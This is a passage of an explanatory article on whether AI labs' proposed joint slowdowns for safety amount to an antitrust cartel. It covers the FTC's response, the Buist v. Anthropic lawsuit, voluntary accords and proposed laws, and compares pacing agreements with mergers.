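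Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. In October, the Trump administration dismissed the AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Ferguson may be more open to guidance than to an exemption, since in 2024 he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

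Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and a court order against joint limits on development speed, computing power and release dates. Arab48 (2026) notes that each company could still slow down on its own for safety reasons.

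Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' support as acceptance. It also uses his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. The complaint does not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

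The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies made an agreement and did not merely express the same opinion. The rapid pace of new releases that autumn may weaken their case, since it does not look like an effective slowdown. No ruling on the claims had been reported by early December. Even a weak case could discourage labs from cooperating, though, because discussing a pause more openly gives plaintiffs more evidence.

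### Voluntary promises and proposed laws

On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which they promised to "self-police". According to an Associated Press report, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Better controls might make a lab safer while it races, but they do not prevent it from competing to develop AI faster than its rivals.

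Two months later, the labs asked for binding rules. In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei suggested that Congress consider independent audits, evaluators inside the labs and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one (Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). He also wants the government to be able to block training or releases. On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with labs proving their safeguards before they pass each new level. Anthropic and OpenAI made their appeals separately (Grande, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*, 2026).

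A law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because a company that slows down to obey a statute does not need an agreement with its competitors. But Congress had passed no new law by early December, and the Banks-Schiff proposal was still a bill. Tam, in *United States*, describes several other bipartisan proposals that had not become law, including some for independent audits and for ways to shut down dangerous systems. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

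### Whether safety cooperation is a cartel

Critics suspect that the largest labs want protection from competitors more than they want safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the proposed cooperation "a cartel by another name". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argued that large labs can afford audits and assessments while small developers cannot. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse".

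The labs have a commercial reason to slow down together. If both agreed to spend almost nothing in the contest for a prize of 100, each would expect about 50 instead of 25. They would gain this even if AI were harmless, so a slowdown that raises the labs' profits is not evidence that they are worried about safety.

Competition from cheaper models strengthens the suspicion. The Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, thinks many of the labs' safety concerns are genuine, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable.

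The timing of the labs' requests somewhat supports the more charitable view. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, long before the current dispute. It has also accepted setbacks, including delays to its release schedule and to the training of its next model. Amodei's latest proposal would let the government stop Anthropic's own releases, which a company interested only in protecting its profits would be unlikely to request. Still, audits and assessments could harm smaller competitors more than they harm Anthropic.

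Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. Cooperation is much less suspicious when it does not require either lab to produce less, as when one lab tests a rival's model or warns it about an accident. An agreement to pause is easier to defend if an outside body decides when a danger justifies it, if it ends on a fixed date unless that body renews it, and if it leaves prices and existing products alone. These terms would make the agreement much harder to use as a cartel, though the labs would still save money while it lasted.

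Exempting small developers would answer part of Sacks's objection. But people can modify downloadable models and remove their safeguards, so a rule that ignored small developers could miss some dangerous systems. A requirement based on what a model can do would be fairer than one based on company size, if small developers could afford the necessary tests.

### A merger compared with an agreement

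Cheating is easier under an agreement than after a merger. Each lab keeps its own chips and researchers and can secretly speed up, so the others need inspectors or some other way to see its internal progress. A merged company has less need to check its own projects, because their managers no longer gain by beating each other. But it can still race against outsiders, and a promise of caution in the merger contract is hard to enforce once the rival that wanted it no longer exists as a separate company.

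Agreements are also much easier to reverse than mergers. If a pause proves unnecessary, the labs can resume work within days. Being able to resume can even hold the agreement together. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either breaks away, provided both prefer pacing to racing. Merged labs can no longer make this threat, though they don't need it. A mistaken merger is difficult to undo, however, because the company would have to divide researchers, chips and models that it had already combined.

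Neither arrangement automatically restrains new competitors. If the leading labs slowed to half speed and an open-weight developer four months behind did not, it would catch up in about eight months. A merged lab that slowed down as much would face the same problem. It could buy the newcomer, but the hope of being bought might attract others. Parties to an agreement could invite the newcomer to join, but it might prefer to wait until it had overtaken them. A law can bind developers that never joined an agreement, at least within one country. Amodei's plan aims to widen the American lead over China, and Chinese state media have criticised it for excluding China.

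An agreement spreads control more widely than a merger does. Each lab keeps its own leaders, who can expose a competitor's misconduct, try a different safety method or leave if the terms become unreasonable. But the freedom to leave also makes the agreement fragile. A strict agreement would give some of the labs' power to the body that limits the pace of development and judges compliance. If the largest labs controlled that body, they could decide together how fast everyone else may advance, much as a merged company would, without combining their businesses.
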